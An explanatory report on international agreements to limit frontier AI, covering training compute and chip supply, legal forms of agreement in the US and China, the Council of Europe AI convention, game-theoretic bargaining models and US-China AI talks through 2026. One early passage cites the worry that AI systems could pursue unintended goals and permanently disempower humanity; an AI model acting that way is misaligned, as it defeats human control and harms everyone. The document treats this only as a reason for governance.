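# Setting the terms of international agreements on advanced AI

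## What an AI agreement contains and who decides on it

In an international agreement on advanced AI, states agree to restrict how they and the companies under their jurisdiction develop or use the most capable AI systems, with some way for each state to check that the others comply. Governments have issued many declarations about AI, but no treaty in force limits how powerful a system anyone may build. Proposals for such a treaty focus on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work). They also focus on the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place.

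### Compute, chips and who holds them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers do not choose these numbers by hand. They run a training process that adjusts the weights little by little until the model predicts text well and performs the tasks they care about. All of this is arithmetic, and the total amount of it is the model's training compute. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. A common rule of thumb for language models is

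training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴.

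Chips matter so much because training runs this large need so many of them. The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40 percent of that in a long training run. At that rate, the 6 × 10²⁴-operation run would take about 475 years on one H100, 30 years on sixteen, and seventeen days on ten thousand. The chips have to be close together and linked by fast connections, so developers house them in data centres that draw as much electricity as a town.

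Few organisations can pay for this. Scher and colleagues estimated that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, ten thousand would cost over $300 million, excluding buildings and power lines. The chips also depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. A handful of American technology companies own or rent most of the large data centres, followed by Chinese companies. Scher and colleagues guessed in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

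People propose limits on AI for several reasons. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants a halt, list economic upheaval from rapid automation, capabilities that weaken deterrence and tempt a state to strike first, cyberattacks, new biological weapons, and surveillance that lets a few people hold extreme power. Their main worry is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended and become able to disempower humanity permanently. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A government that does not share that fear may still want limits because it cares more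 about its deterrent or about unemployment.

### The parts of an agreement

An agreement that restricts AI has five parts. The limits define what the parties may not do, such as train a model with more than a set amount of compute. Verification is how parties gain confidence that others are keeping the agreement. It depends heavily on the detection probability, which is the chance that someone finds a given breach in time to respond. Enforcement covers the consequences for a party that breaches the agreement, and the threat of them. Membership covers which states are in the agreement and how others join. Duration covers how long the limits last and how parties revise them or withdraw. The duration terms may include a relaxation condition, which loosens the limits once the parties have met it.

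Scher and colleagues wrote a full draft that fills in all five. It would ban the largest training runs and some research on algorithms. Inspectors would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s outside a monitored facility. Export controls, sanctions and visa bans would put pressure on states that broke the rules or stayed out, and the coalition would disrupt a superintelligence project directly if it had to. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement and try to bring in every other country. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

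The parts of an agreement constrain one another, so whoever drafts the limits also decides how well compliance can be verified. A ban on big training runs is fairly easy to check, because frontier developers need thousands of specialised chips. Algorithm research leaves no such physical trace, so Scher and colleagues rely on interviews and whistleblowers to verify a ban on it.

### Legal forms and who can consent

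States can put the same promises into instruments with different legal force. In international law, a "treaty" is any binding agreement between states. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), written for the US Congress, explains that American usage is narrower. There, a treaty is a binding agreement that the Senate has approved, and any other binding agreement is an executive agreement. A political commitment is not legally binding, though breaking it can damage a government's reputation. One example is the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety of November 2023, which both the United States and China joined. An incident channel is a smaller step, a standing line through which officials can warn each other or ask questions when something goes wrong. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline with a memorandum in 1963. Leaders can agree on a political commitment or an incident channel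 without asking a legislature, at summits such as those the United States and China held in 2026.

| Form | Whose consent the United States needs | Binding in international law |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty (American sense) | President and two-thirds of the Senate | Yes |
| Congressional-executive agreement | President and Congress, by ordinary legislation | Yes |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | President | Yes |
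| Political commitment | President or other officials | No |
| Incident channel | Depends on the instrument that creates it | Depends on the instrument |

With all 100 senators voting, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s. The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. Conditions called reservations change US obligations under the treaty, so they also need the other side's agreement. A Chinese government that had bargained with the president could then have to bargain again with the Senate.

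Consent to an agreement also does not by itself give the government control over companies. Many provisions in American agreements are not self-executing, which means they bind the country internationally but courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law. Rules telling private companies which models they may train would very probably need such a law. Congress may also override an earlier treaty within the United States, according to *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law, but this leaves the country in breach of its duty to the treaty partner.

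China's constitution gives the State Council, the government's cabinet, the power to conclude treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, and the president then carries out the decision. The Communist Party's leadership directs all these bodies, so the Standing Committee is unlikely to reject an agreement the top leader has accepted. China therefore has more reason to doubt that the United States will ratify an agreement it has signed than the United States has to doubt that China will, although ratification would not guarantee that China kept the agreement.

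### Reservation points and the zone of agreement

Suppose the owner of a painting wants at least 90 for it and a buyer will pay at most 100. These figures are their reservation points, the worst terms each would accept. Both prefer any price between 90 and 100 to no sale, and that range is the zone of agreement. At 96, the seller gets 6 more than her minimum and the buyer pays 4 less than his maximum. If the buyer's maximum were 85, the zone would be empty, and even skilled negotiators could not reach a sale that both wanted.

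A reservation point depends on what a party expects to happen without a deal. If a second bidder offers the seller 97, her minimum rises to 97 and the zone shrinks to three. A reservation point also depends on trust. Suppose the buyer pays by cheque, and the seller thinks there is a 10 percent chance it will bounce after the painting has gone. A price *p* is now worth only 0.9*p* to her, so she needs at least 100 to get the equivalent of 90. The zone has shrunk to a single price, although neither of them values the painting any differently. A bank guarantee that cuts the risk to 2 percent lowers her minimum to about 92 and restores most of the zone. Verification and enforcement can likewise widen the zone for an AI agreement by reducing the risk that the other side will break it.

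States bargain over many terms at once, and they have good reason to hide their reservation points, the worst terms they would accept. A state's reservation point also depends on who within it must approve the agreement. For a treaty that the president supports, the American reservation point is in effect that of the 67th most willing senator, while for an executive agreement on the president's own authority it is the president's. Changing the legal form can therefore determine whether any terms are acceptable to all sides, even if the limits in the text stay the same.

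### The Council of Europe convention

Governments have drafted one binding treaty on AI in general, known for short as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). They must protect privacy and equality, assess risks, and give people a way to complain when an AI system significantly affects their rights.

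These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The convention exempts national security activities and national defence. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights. Each party appoints its own oversight body and reports to the others within two years of joining. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and any party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

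The negotiations are a good example of how reservation points shape a treaty. Hoxtell (2025) reconstructed them from interviews for *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a paper for the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default. American negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only on public uses of AI, because Congress had passed no general AI law and the Biden administration had little power of its own over companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the Americans, who prevailed. The Europeans lost little by giving in, since the EU's own AI Act would bind companies in Europe regardless of the convention.

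The positions were reversed on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that states that abuse human rights could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree, and the exemption stayed. Civil-society groups objected to both outcomes, arguing that most of the risk to rights comes from companies and that the security exemption could cover abuses. Hoxtell expects the exemptions to weaken the treaty's effect, but says the flexible text makes it easier for a wide range of states to join.

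The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. By 23 October 2026 only the European Union had ratified, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the entry in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl). The EU ratified on 15 May at a meeting of ministers (Council of Europe, 2026). It is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members. Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified.

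Even in force, the convention would not limit frontier AI. The Council of Europe (2024) states in its explanatory report that the convention is meant to regulate activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, not AI technologies "as such". The exemption for research and development covers most of the work that a limit on frontier models would have to restrict, because training happens before release. Hoxtell found that officials resisted prescriptive rules on research for fear of stifling innovation. The companies that train the models are subject to whatever measures their own government chooses. The closest provision to a prohibition requires each party to assess for itself whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban.

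The convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so the parties could in principle add one on frontier models. National defence would be hard to include, because the organisation's founding statute excludes it. China took no part in the negotiations, and could join only after the convention had entered into force and only if every existing party agreed to invite it.

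## Working out whether a deal is possible

A small model can extend the painting example to an AI agreement between two states, A and B. For each state, it compares the expected result of racing to build more advanced AI with the expected result of an agreement to hold back. The numbers are invented and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The model can therefore show how beliefs, dangers and inspections together determine whether a zone of agreement exists, but not whether the United States and China could agree.

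### A model with two states

Suppose that advanced AI will bring benefits worth V, and that in a race the state that comes out ahead takes them all. State A believes its chance of coming out ahead is wA, and state B believes its own chance is wB. Racing also brings a chance rN of a catastrophe that costs each state L, whoever is ahead. Without a deal, each state therefore expects

w·V − rN·L

Under a deal, the states divide the benefits. Each gets a share s, and the two shares add up to 1. The chance of catastrophe falls to rD. In return, each state bears a cost c, which covers both the inspections and the secrets they expose. It also runs a risk q that the other side cheats without getting caught, which would do harm H. Each state now expects

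s·V − rD·L − c − q·H

A state prefers the deal when this is more than it expects from racing. Rearranging the terms, its share has to be at least

w − [(rN − rD)·L − c − q·H] / V

This share is the state's reservation point. The part in square brackets is the net gain from restraint: the catastrophe losses a state avoids, minus the cost of inspections and the expected harm from cheating. Subtracting both reservation points from 1 gives the width of the zone of agreement:

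width = 1 − (wA + wB) + 2·[(rN − rD)·L − c − q·H] / V

| | Base case | Failing case |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of advanced AI, V | 100 | 100 |
| Loss in a catastrophe, L | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A's belief that it would come out ahead, wA | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B's belief that it would come out ahead, wB | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Chance of catastrophe when racing, rN | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Chance of catastrophe under a deal, rD | 0.01 | 0.01 |
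| Cost of inspections and exposed secrets, c | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of undetected cheating, q | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Harm from undetected cheating, H | 100 | 100 |
| **Net gain from restraint** | 25 | 5 |
| **Smallest share A would accept** | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| **Smallest share B would accept** | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| **Width of the zone** | 0.50 | −0.30 |

In the base case, a deal cuts each state's expected catastrophe losses from 50 to 10. Subtracting 5 for inspections and 10 for the expected harm from cheating leaves each state a net gain of 25, a quarter of V. Each can therefore accept a share of the benefits up to 0.25 smaller than its chance of winning the race. Both states would accept any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.95 of the benefits.

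In the case where no deal is possible, the states think racing is less dangerous, and each believes it will probably win. Each insists on at least 0.65 of the benefits, and no division can give them both that much. If the true odds are even, an equal split would leave each state 5 better off than racing, but neither believes this.

When the two beliefs add up to 1, a zone exists whenever the net gain from restraint is positive, however large the prize. If they add up to more than 1, the net gain needed to open a zone grows with the size of the prize. In the failing case, the beliefs add up to 1.4, so the net gain would have to exceed 20. If V were 200, the net gain would have to exceed 40. Overconfidence is therefore most damaging when both states think AI will be enormously valuable to the winner.

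### Why both sides may expect to win

The model's logic comes from the theory of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when both would do better by agreeing on the outcome in advance. He imagined two players who have to divide $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. The $20 cost of fighting creates this range, much as the danger of catastrophe creates the zone in the AI model. If both players are certain they would win, each values fighting at $80, and the range disappears.

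Rational people with the same evidence should agree on the odds, so Fearon attributes rational disagreement about who would win to private information, which each side has reason to misrepresent. In the AI model, if A convinces B that A's chance of winning is one percentage point higher than B thought, B will settle for a share one point smaller. A government can therefore gain by exaggerating how good its unreleased models are, and its rival has good reason to doubt its claims. Proving them would be risky, because a rival that examined the models or the training methods could copy them.

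Disagreement can also arise without private information, because analysts with identical facts can reach different conclusions about a hard question. Fearon calls this explanation entirely plausible but not fully rationalist. Forecasting AI is hard in this way, so each government might still expect to win even if both disclosed everything.

The model also assumes that the states can divide the benefits as finely as they like. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, since states can usually pay each other or link one issue to another. But an AI agreement may contain no such payments. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a deal in which the United States and China only warn each other about large training runs, and points out that a leading state that expects a lasting monopoly would have no reason to join. In the model's base case, a leading state certain of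 winning would still accept 0.75 of the benefits, because it fears catastrophe too. But it would have to give up its lead now and trust its rival to leave it that share later.

### Promises that a state may want to break

Fearon calls this lack of trust a commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a bargain to a fight and still not reach it, because one of them would later have reason to break it and no higher authority could enforce it. The terms q and H represent this problem crudely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to superintelligence and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

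The model also shows how good the checks have to be. With the other base-case numbers unchanged, the zone stays open until the chance of undetected cheating, q, reaches 0.35. If racing carried a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the zone would stay open until q reached 0.85. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues more generally that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that verification "could be far from perfect" and still allow cooperation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that an agreement that reduces the danger more is also more stable, because a state loses more by abandoning it. Both arguments apply only to governments that believe in the danger. If racing carries a 3 percent chance of catastrophe, the base-case zone closes once q reaches 0.15.

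Even two states that want a mutual pause may end up racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race or pause, and assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they give it too little weight, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, under some conditions, each state pauses if it is sure the other will, and otherwise races. Under other conditions, the leader pauses and the state behind races to overtake it. So even when a zone of agreement exists, the states may not act on it without enough assurance that both will pause.

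The temptation to cheat can grow while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a game in which a country that is six months behind could secretly advance during a pause. At first it would need 12 months to catch up, because 81 percent of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that flow weakens as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so by month 24 it could secretly catch up in 5.74 months. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when the leader has less time to respond, and from month 18.9 that monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to at least one of the countries. The zone can therefore close after the parties sign, even if neither changes its goals. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan's numbers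 are illustrative too, and they include a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

### Long agreements and hard bargaining

A wide zone leaves the states a lot to bargain over. In the base case, half of all the benefits could go to either side. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models both this bargaining and the problem of keeping the deal afterwards. The states first hold out over which of two deals to adopt. Then they carry it out year after year, and either can gain for a while by cheating. If one catches the other cheating, both stop cooperating for good.

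Suppose cooperation produces total benefits of 1 a year and a state receives z of them. Cheating pays it *a* a year until the other side detects it and responds, which takes Δ years. After that, the breakdown costs it *k* a year. If it discounts future benefits at a rate *d*, it keeps the deal as long as

d·Δ ≤ ln[(a + k) / (a − z)]

With *a* = 20, *k* = 1 and an equal split (*z* = 0.5), a state that discounts the future by 10 percent a year keeps the deal if the other side would respond within about nine months. At 5 percent, it keeps the deal even if the response would take about 18 months. Patience therefore makes an agreement easier to enforce. An unequal split makes it harder. With *z* = 0.2 and a 10 percent discount rate, the limit on response time falls to about seven months for the state with the smaller share.

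Patience has the opposite effect on bargaining over the terms, because it encourages states to hold out. A state that expects a deal to last gains more from securing better terms, and a patient state minds the wait less. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one, measured against no agreement, and the states discount the future by 10 percent a year. They then have about a 63 percent chance of settling within a year, and the average delay is one year. By the same formula, a 5 percent discount rate doubles the average delay to two years. These figures describe the slowest outcome consistent with rational play in his model. He also acknowledges that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when states can propose many compromises instead of choosing between two deals.

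If the result carries over to AI, a halt that could last decades, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, would give both governments a strong reason to hold out for better terms. They would have less reason to hold out if the agreement were shorter. The same is true if they believed catastrophe could come soon, because Fearon finds that states settle faster when going without an agreement harms them more.

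### Inspections that reveal too much

So far, c and q have been separate numbers. In practice, closer inspections usually reduce the chance of undetected cheating but expose more secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and the other might monitor it. Monitoring has to make detection likely enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking or building up its own forces. If a state can watch its rival well enough from outside, with spies or satellites, the two can agree without inspections. If they need inspections, a deal is possible only when some level of access meets both requirements. In an online appendix, they show that similar results hold when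 both states can arm.

Three inspection regimes, again with invented numbers and otherwise the base case, show how the trade-off affects the zone:

| Inspections | Cost and exposed secrets, c | Chance of undetected cheating, q | Width of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Moderate | 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Very intrusive | 50 | 0.01 | −0.22 |

Only moderate inspections leave room for a deal. If inspections exposed enough secrets to raise c from 5 to 30, that moderate range would shrink to a single point. Even so, the table understates the problem because it counts exposed secrets only as a loss to the inspected state, while Coe and Vaynman emphasise that the inspecting state may gain and use them. In their model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could increase access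 until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the harm to security from exposed secrets, so his figure of 18.9 months may be too optimistic.

### The evidence and a rival explanation

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three sets of negotiations, including those with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction. Spying from outside could not provide it, since Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear and biological work before. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. But the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether inspections endangered the regime. Iraq obstructed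 many of these inspections even though it had suspended the programmes by 1996, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain refused. Its ministers feared that inspectors would reveal how weak British forces were, and that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise of protection.

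The negotiations on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s come closest to a controlled comparison, because the weapons stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round, negotiators agreed on a sensor at one missile factory that could recognise banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987. But Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. The value of c therefore depends on both the technology and what a government believes inspections will reveal.

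Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much spending the trade-off caused, because they chose the cases themselves and show only that the trade-off was sometimes severe in each setting, not that it explains every failed negotiation.

Fearon had already offered a different explanation for part of the Cold War. He argues that in the 1950s the terms were a bigger obstacle than monitoring. He accepts that the fear of spying was real. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman promised that inspectors would not spy, Nikita Khrushchev replied that nobody can stop a mouse from going for the cheese. But in a memo of June 1955, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output forever, and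 that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". On this reading, the United States was holding out for a better deal and would have refused even an agreement it could verify. Fearon adds that American officers who objected to a later arms agreement on grounds of monitoring often disliked its terms.

Coe and Vaynman reply to such arguments that even a government confident of superiority should prefer to get it at the lowest cost, so confidence alone cannot explain why it refuses a deal. But a government may hold out because it expects its rival to concede more later. Their model leaves little room for this, because bargaining ends when a state rejects an offer. The evidence for their theory is strongest where a government wanted limits but refused the inspections, as Britain did. It is weaker for the 1950s, when the American government was unsure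 whether it wanted a deal at all. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* likewise argues that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before enforceability matters.

Both explanations could apply to AI. To check a large training run, inspectors might need information about a company's models, data and code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies these as secrets that verification must protect and describes ways to protect them, but many of the necessary tools still need to be built or thoroughly tested. The same data centre may also run commercial, intelligence and military work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how such mixed uses affect arms control. As Daley explains its argument, missile silos are easy to tell apart from civilian buildings, while a fermenter could be making beer,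 vaccines or biological weapons. He places AI computing between the two. Better analysis would help inspectors detect forbidden training but also let them learn more from the same records, so he concludes that better monitoring can leave less room for agreement.

### What the two-state model leaves out

The model assumes that both states estimate the danger equally, but in practice they may disagree. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that signatories may differ in how strongly they believe in AI risk, and assumes that those who believe in it more will care less about sovereignty and perfect verification. Suppose that in the base case A thinks racing is no more dangerous than a deal, while B still sees a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. A now needs 0.85 of the benefits and B still needs only 0.05, so the zone shrinks from 0.50 to 0.10. A deal remains possible, but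 B, the more worried state, can get at most 0.15 of the benefits. Each government therefore has a reason to hide how worried it is.

The model may also need more than two states. Roussel and colleagues justify using two on the grounds that computing infrastructure and talent are highly concentrated, while Daley expects a real agreement to depend on other countries that host chips and cloud services. More members mean more potential cheats. If each of four partners has an independent 10 percent chance of cheating undetected, the chance that at least one does is 34 percent. If the other base-case numbers stay the same and the harm doesn't depend on how many cheat, each state's net gain from restraint falls from 25 to less than 1. A state that stays outside the agreement and keeps racing would also raise rD for everyone else.

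Finally, the model treats each state as a single decision-maker, although leaders have interests of their own. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders benefit while soldiers and citizens suffer, but he considers them very important in practice. A leader who expects to leave office soon may care less about a later catastrophe than the public does. Iraq would have gained from a deal on inspections, but Saddam would have borne much of the danger personally. But according to New Books Network's page on *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a later book by Vaynman, she argues that uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

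## Estimating what the United States and China would accept

In the two-state model, both reservation points came from numbers in a table. Real governments hide theirs, so a negotiator has to estimate them from public statements, actions that require sacrifice, unofficial conversations and domestic politics. The result is a counterpart model, an explicit estimate of what another party wants, believes and would accept. The American and Chinese governments have said little in public about limits on AI, but their meetings since 2024 give enough evidence for a rough estimate.

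### Learning from words and actions

Public statements are easy to collect, but a government can praise AI safety whether or not it would accept limits. Suppose a negotiator sees a 30 percent chance that the other government would let inspectors into its data centres. Its leader then gives a warm speech about safe AI. A government that would accept inspectors might give such a speech 90 percent of the time, and one that would refuse them 70 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the estimate rises only to

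(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 36 percent

Suppose the government instead opens one data centre to foreign experts. That exposes some secrets, so a willing government might do it 40 percent of the time and an unwilling one only 5 percent. The same formula gives a 77 percent chance that the government is willing. These numbers are invented, but analysts can judge any action by how often a government with no interest in a deal would have done the same thing.

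In unofficial dialogues, which diplomats call track two, academics and retired officials can explore terms that no serving official could safely propose. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, China wants more of these meetings, and participants say the meetings lay the groundwork for formal talks. American officials are sceptical and allege that China sends spies. A negotiator also has to judge how well each participant knows the leadership's views.

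A common mistake is to assume that the other side thinks as you do. American officials did this when they interpreted Saddam Hussein's fear of inspectors as a sign of guilt. According to the same article, Americans tend to treat AI as a source of strategic advantage, while China tends to present it as a source of economic gain. An American team that overlooked this difference might offer military reassurance when China would have conceded more in exchange for access to chips.

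Negotiators can also mistake an opening position for a final one. A seller who would accept 90 for a painting may first ask for 130. In the missile talks of the 1980s, the United States demanded inspections at any time and place but later dropped the demand. But some refusals are sincere, and a negotiator who treats them all as bluffs will waste time and goodwill. It helps to track how far a party has moved and what it got in return.

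### Deals that must also pass at home

Robert Putnam, a political scientist, described diplomacy as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Leaders bargain with each other at one level, and at the other each needs support at home from legislators, ministries, companies or voters. Putnam called the set of deals that would get this support a state's win-set. Two leaders can carry out a deal only if it lies in both win-sets.

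His main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. In each government, some officials already wanted the step that foreigners were demanding, and the deal helped them win the argument. A negotiator should therefore look for the other side's internal allies as well as its opponents.

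Domestic politics can change the terms a state would accept. In the base case of the two-state model, State A would accept as little as 0.45 of the benefits because it sees a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in a race. Suppose A's president believes this, but the legislators whose votes the president needs put the chance at 3 percent. They would insist on at least 0.65. The zone of agreement shrinks from 0.50 to 0.30, and the most B can get falls from 0.55 to 0.35. Opposition at home makes a deal less likely but gives A better terms if there is one, so leaders have a reason to exaggerate that opposition. They may also sign an agreement in good faith and then fail to get it approved, which Putnam calls involuntary defection.

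Nothing that President Trump and President Xi have agreed on AI so far has needed a vote in Congress, but binding limits on American companies probably would need one. Members of Trump's administration also disagree with each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, has acknowledged and then played down a disagreement with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over restrictions on AI chips.

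The United States and China might accept an AI agreement more easily as part of a larger package. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips. He also said that a farm deal could help Trump in agricultural states after Republican losses in the midterm elections. Chinese soybean purchases could therefore make Trump more willing to accept an AI agreement that would win him few votes by itself.

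Xi does not need to fear a hostile legislature, but domestic politics also constrains the Chinese side. Several agencies oversee AI, which makes it harder for the Americans to work out who can negotiate, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. Seth Center, who led the American team in the 2024 talks, complains that China's scripted diplomacy does not suit such a new and changing subject. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University in Beijing thinks the Communist Party might set up a "leading group" on AI. The party uses such groups, often chaired by Xi, to settle matters that cross ministries. Setting one up for AI would be better evidence of serious intent than another speech, because the group could authorise concessions.

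### From Geneva to the Washington summit

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks failed, partly because the Americans wanted to discuss technical matters and the Chinese preferred broader ones. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments could evidently agree on a principle, but this one required little of them, since the United States had already adopted it as policy in 2022 and the statement gave neither side a way to check on the other.

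Trump and Xi agreed to resume AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China may have valued the talks mainly as part of a calmer relationship. Analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged that Chinese leaders wanted to prolong the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls (*Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, 2026). Four months after the meeting, the two sides had signed nothing on AI, and American chips licensed for export were still not reaching China (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

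American officials had hoped for a separate round of AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington, and above all for a working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate. Instead, AI became one item in trade talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the talks in a single sentence. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. China got its talks, in a setting where tariffs and chips were also up for discussion, but the United States did not get its working group.

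On 24 September, the day of the summit, Trump said of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", work together against misuse and keep AI under human control. Xi did not ask for any limit on how powerful AI may become, so his position was closer to Trump's than it sounded.

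The summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. The two governments describe these in almost the same words, except for the name of the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence" and says both leaders agreed to use that term (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The official Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese list places it "in" November.

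The disagreement over the name could matter in a binding text. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, rather than the superhuman systems that researchers mean, so a limit on "super intelligence" could cover every chatbot or no existing system, depending on whose meaning applies. A Chinese official who hears Trump speak of guardrails for "super intelligence" should not conclude that he wants to restrict superhuman systems.

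The White House fact sheet also does not define what counts as an incident for the channel. In the New York talks, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The Trump administration was willing to talk to China directly, but not to create an institution with authority over American AI.

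### What the governments reported from Shenzhen

Bessent described more ambitious plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

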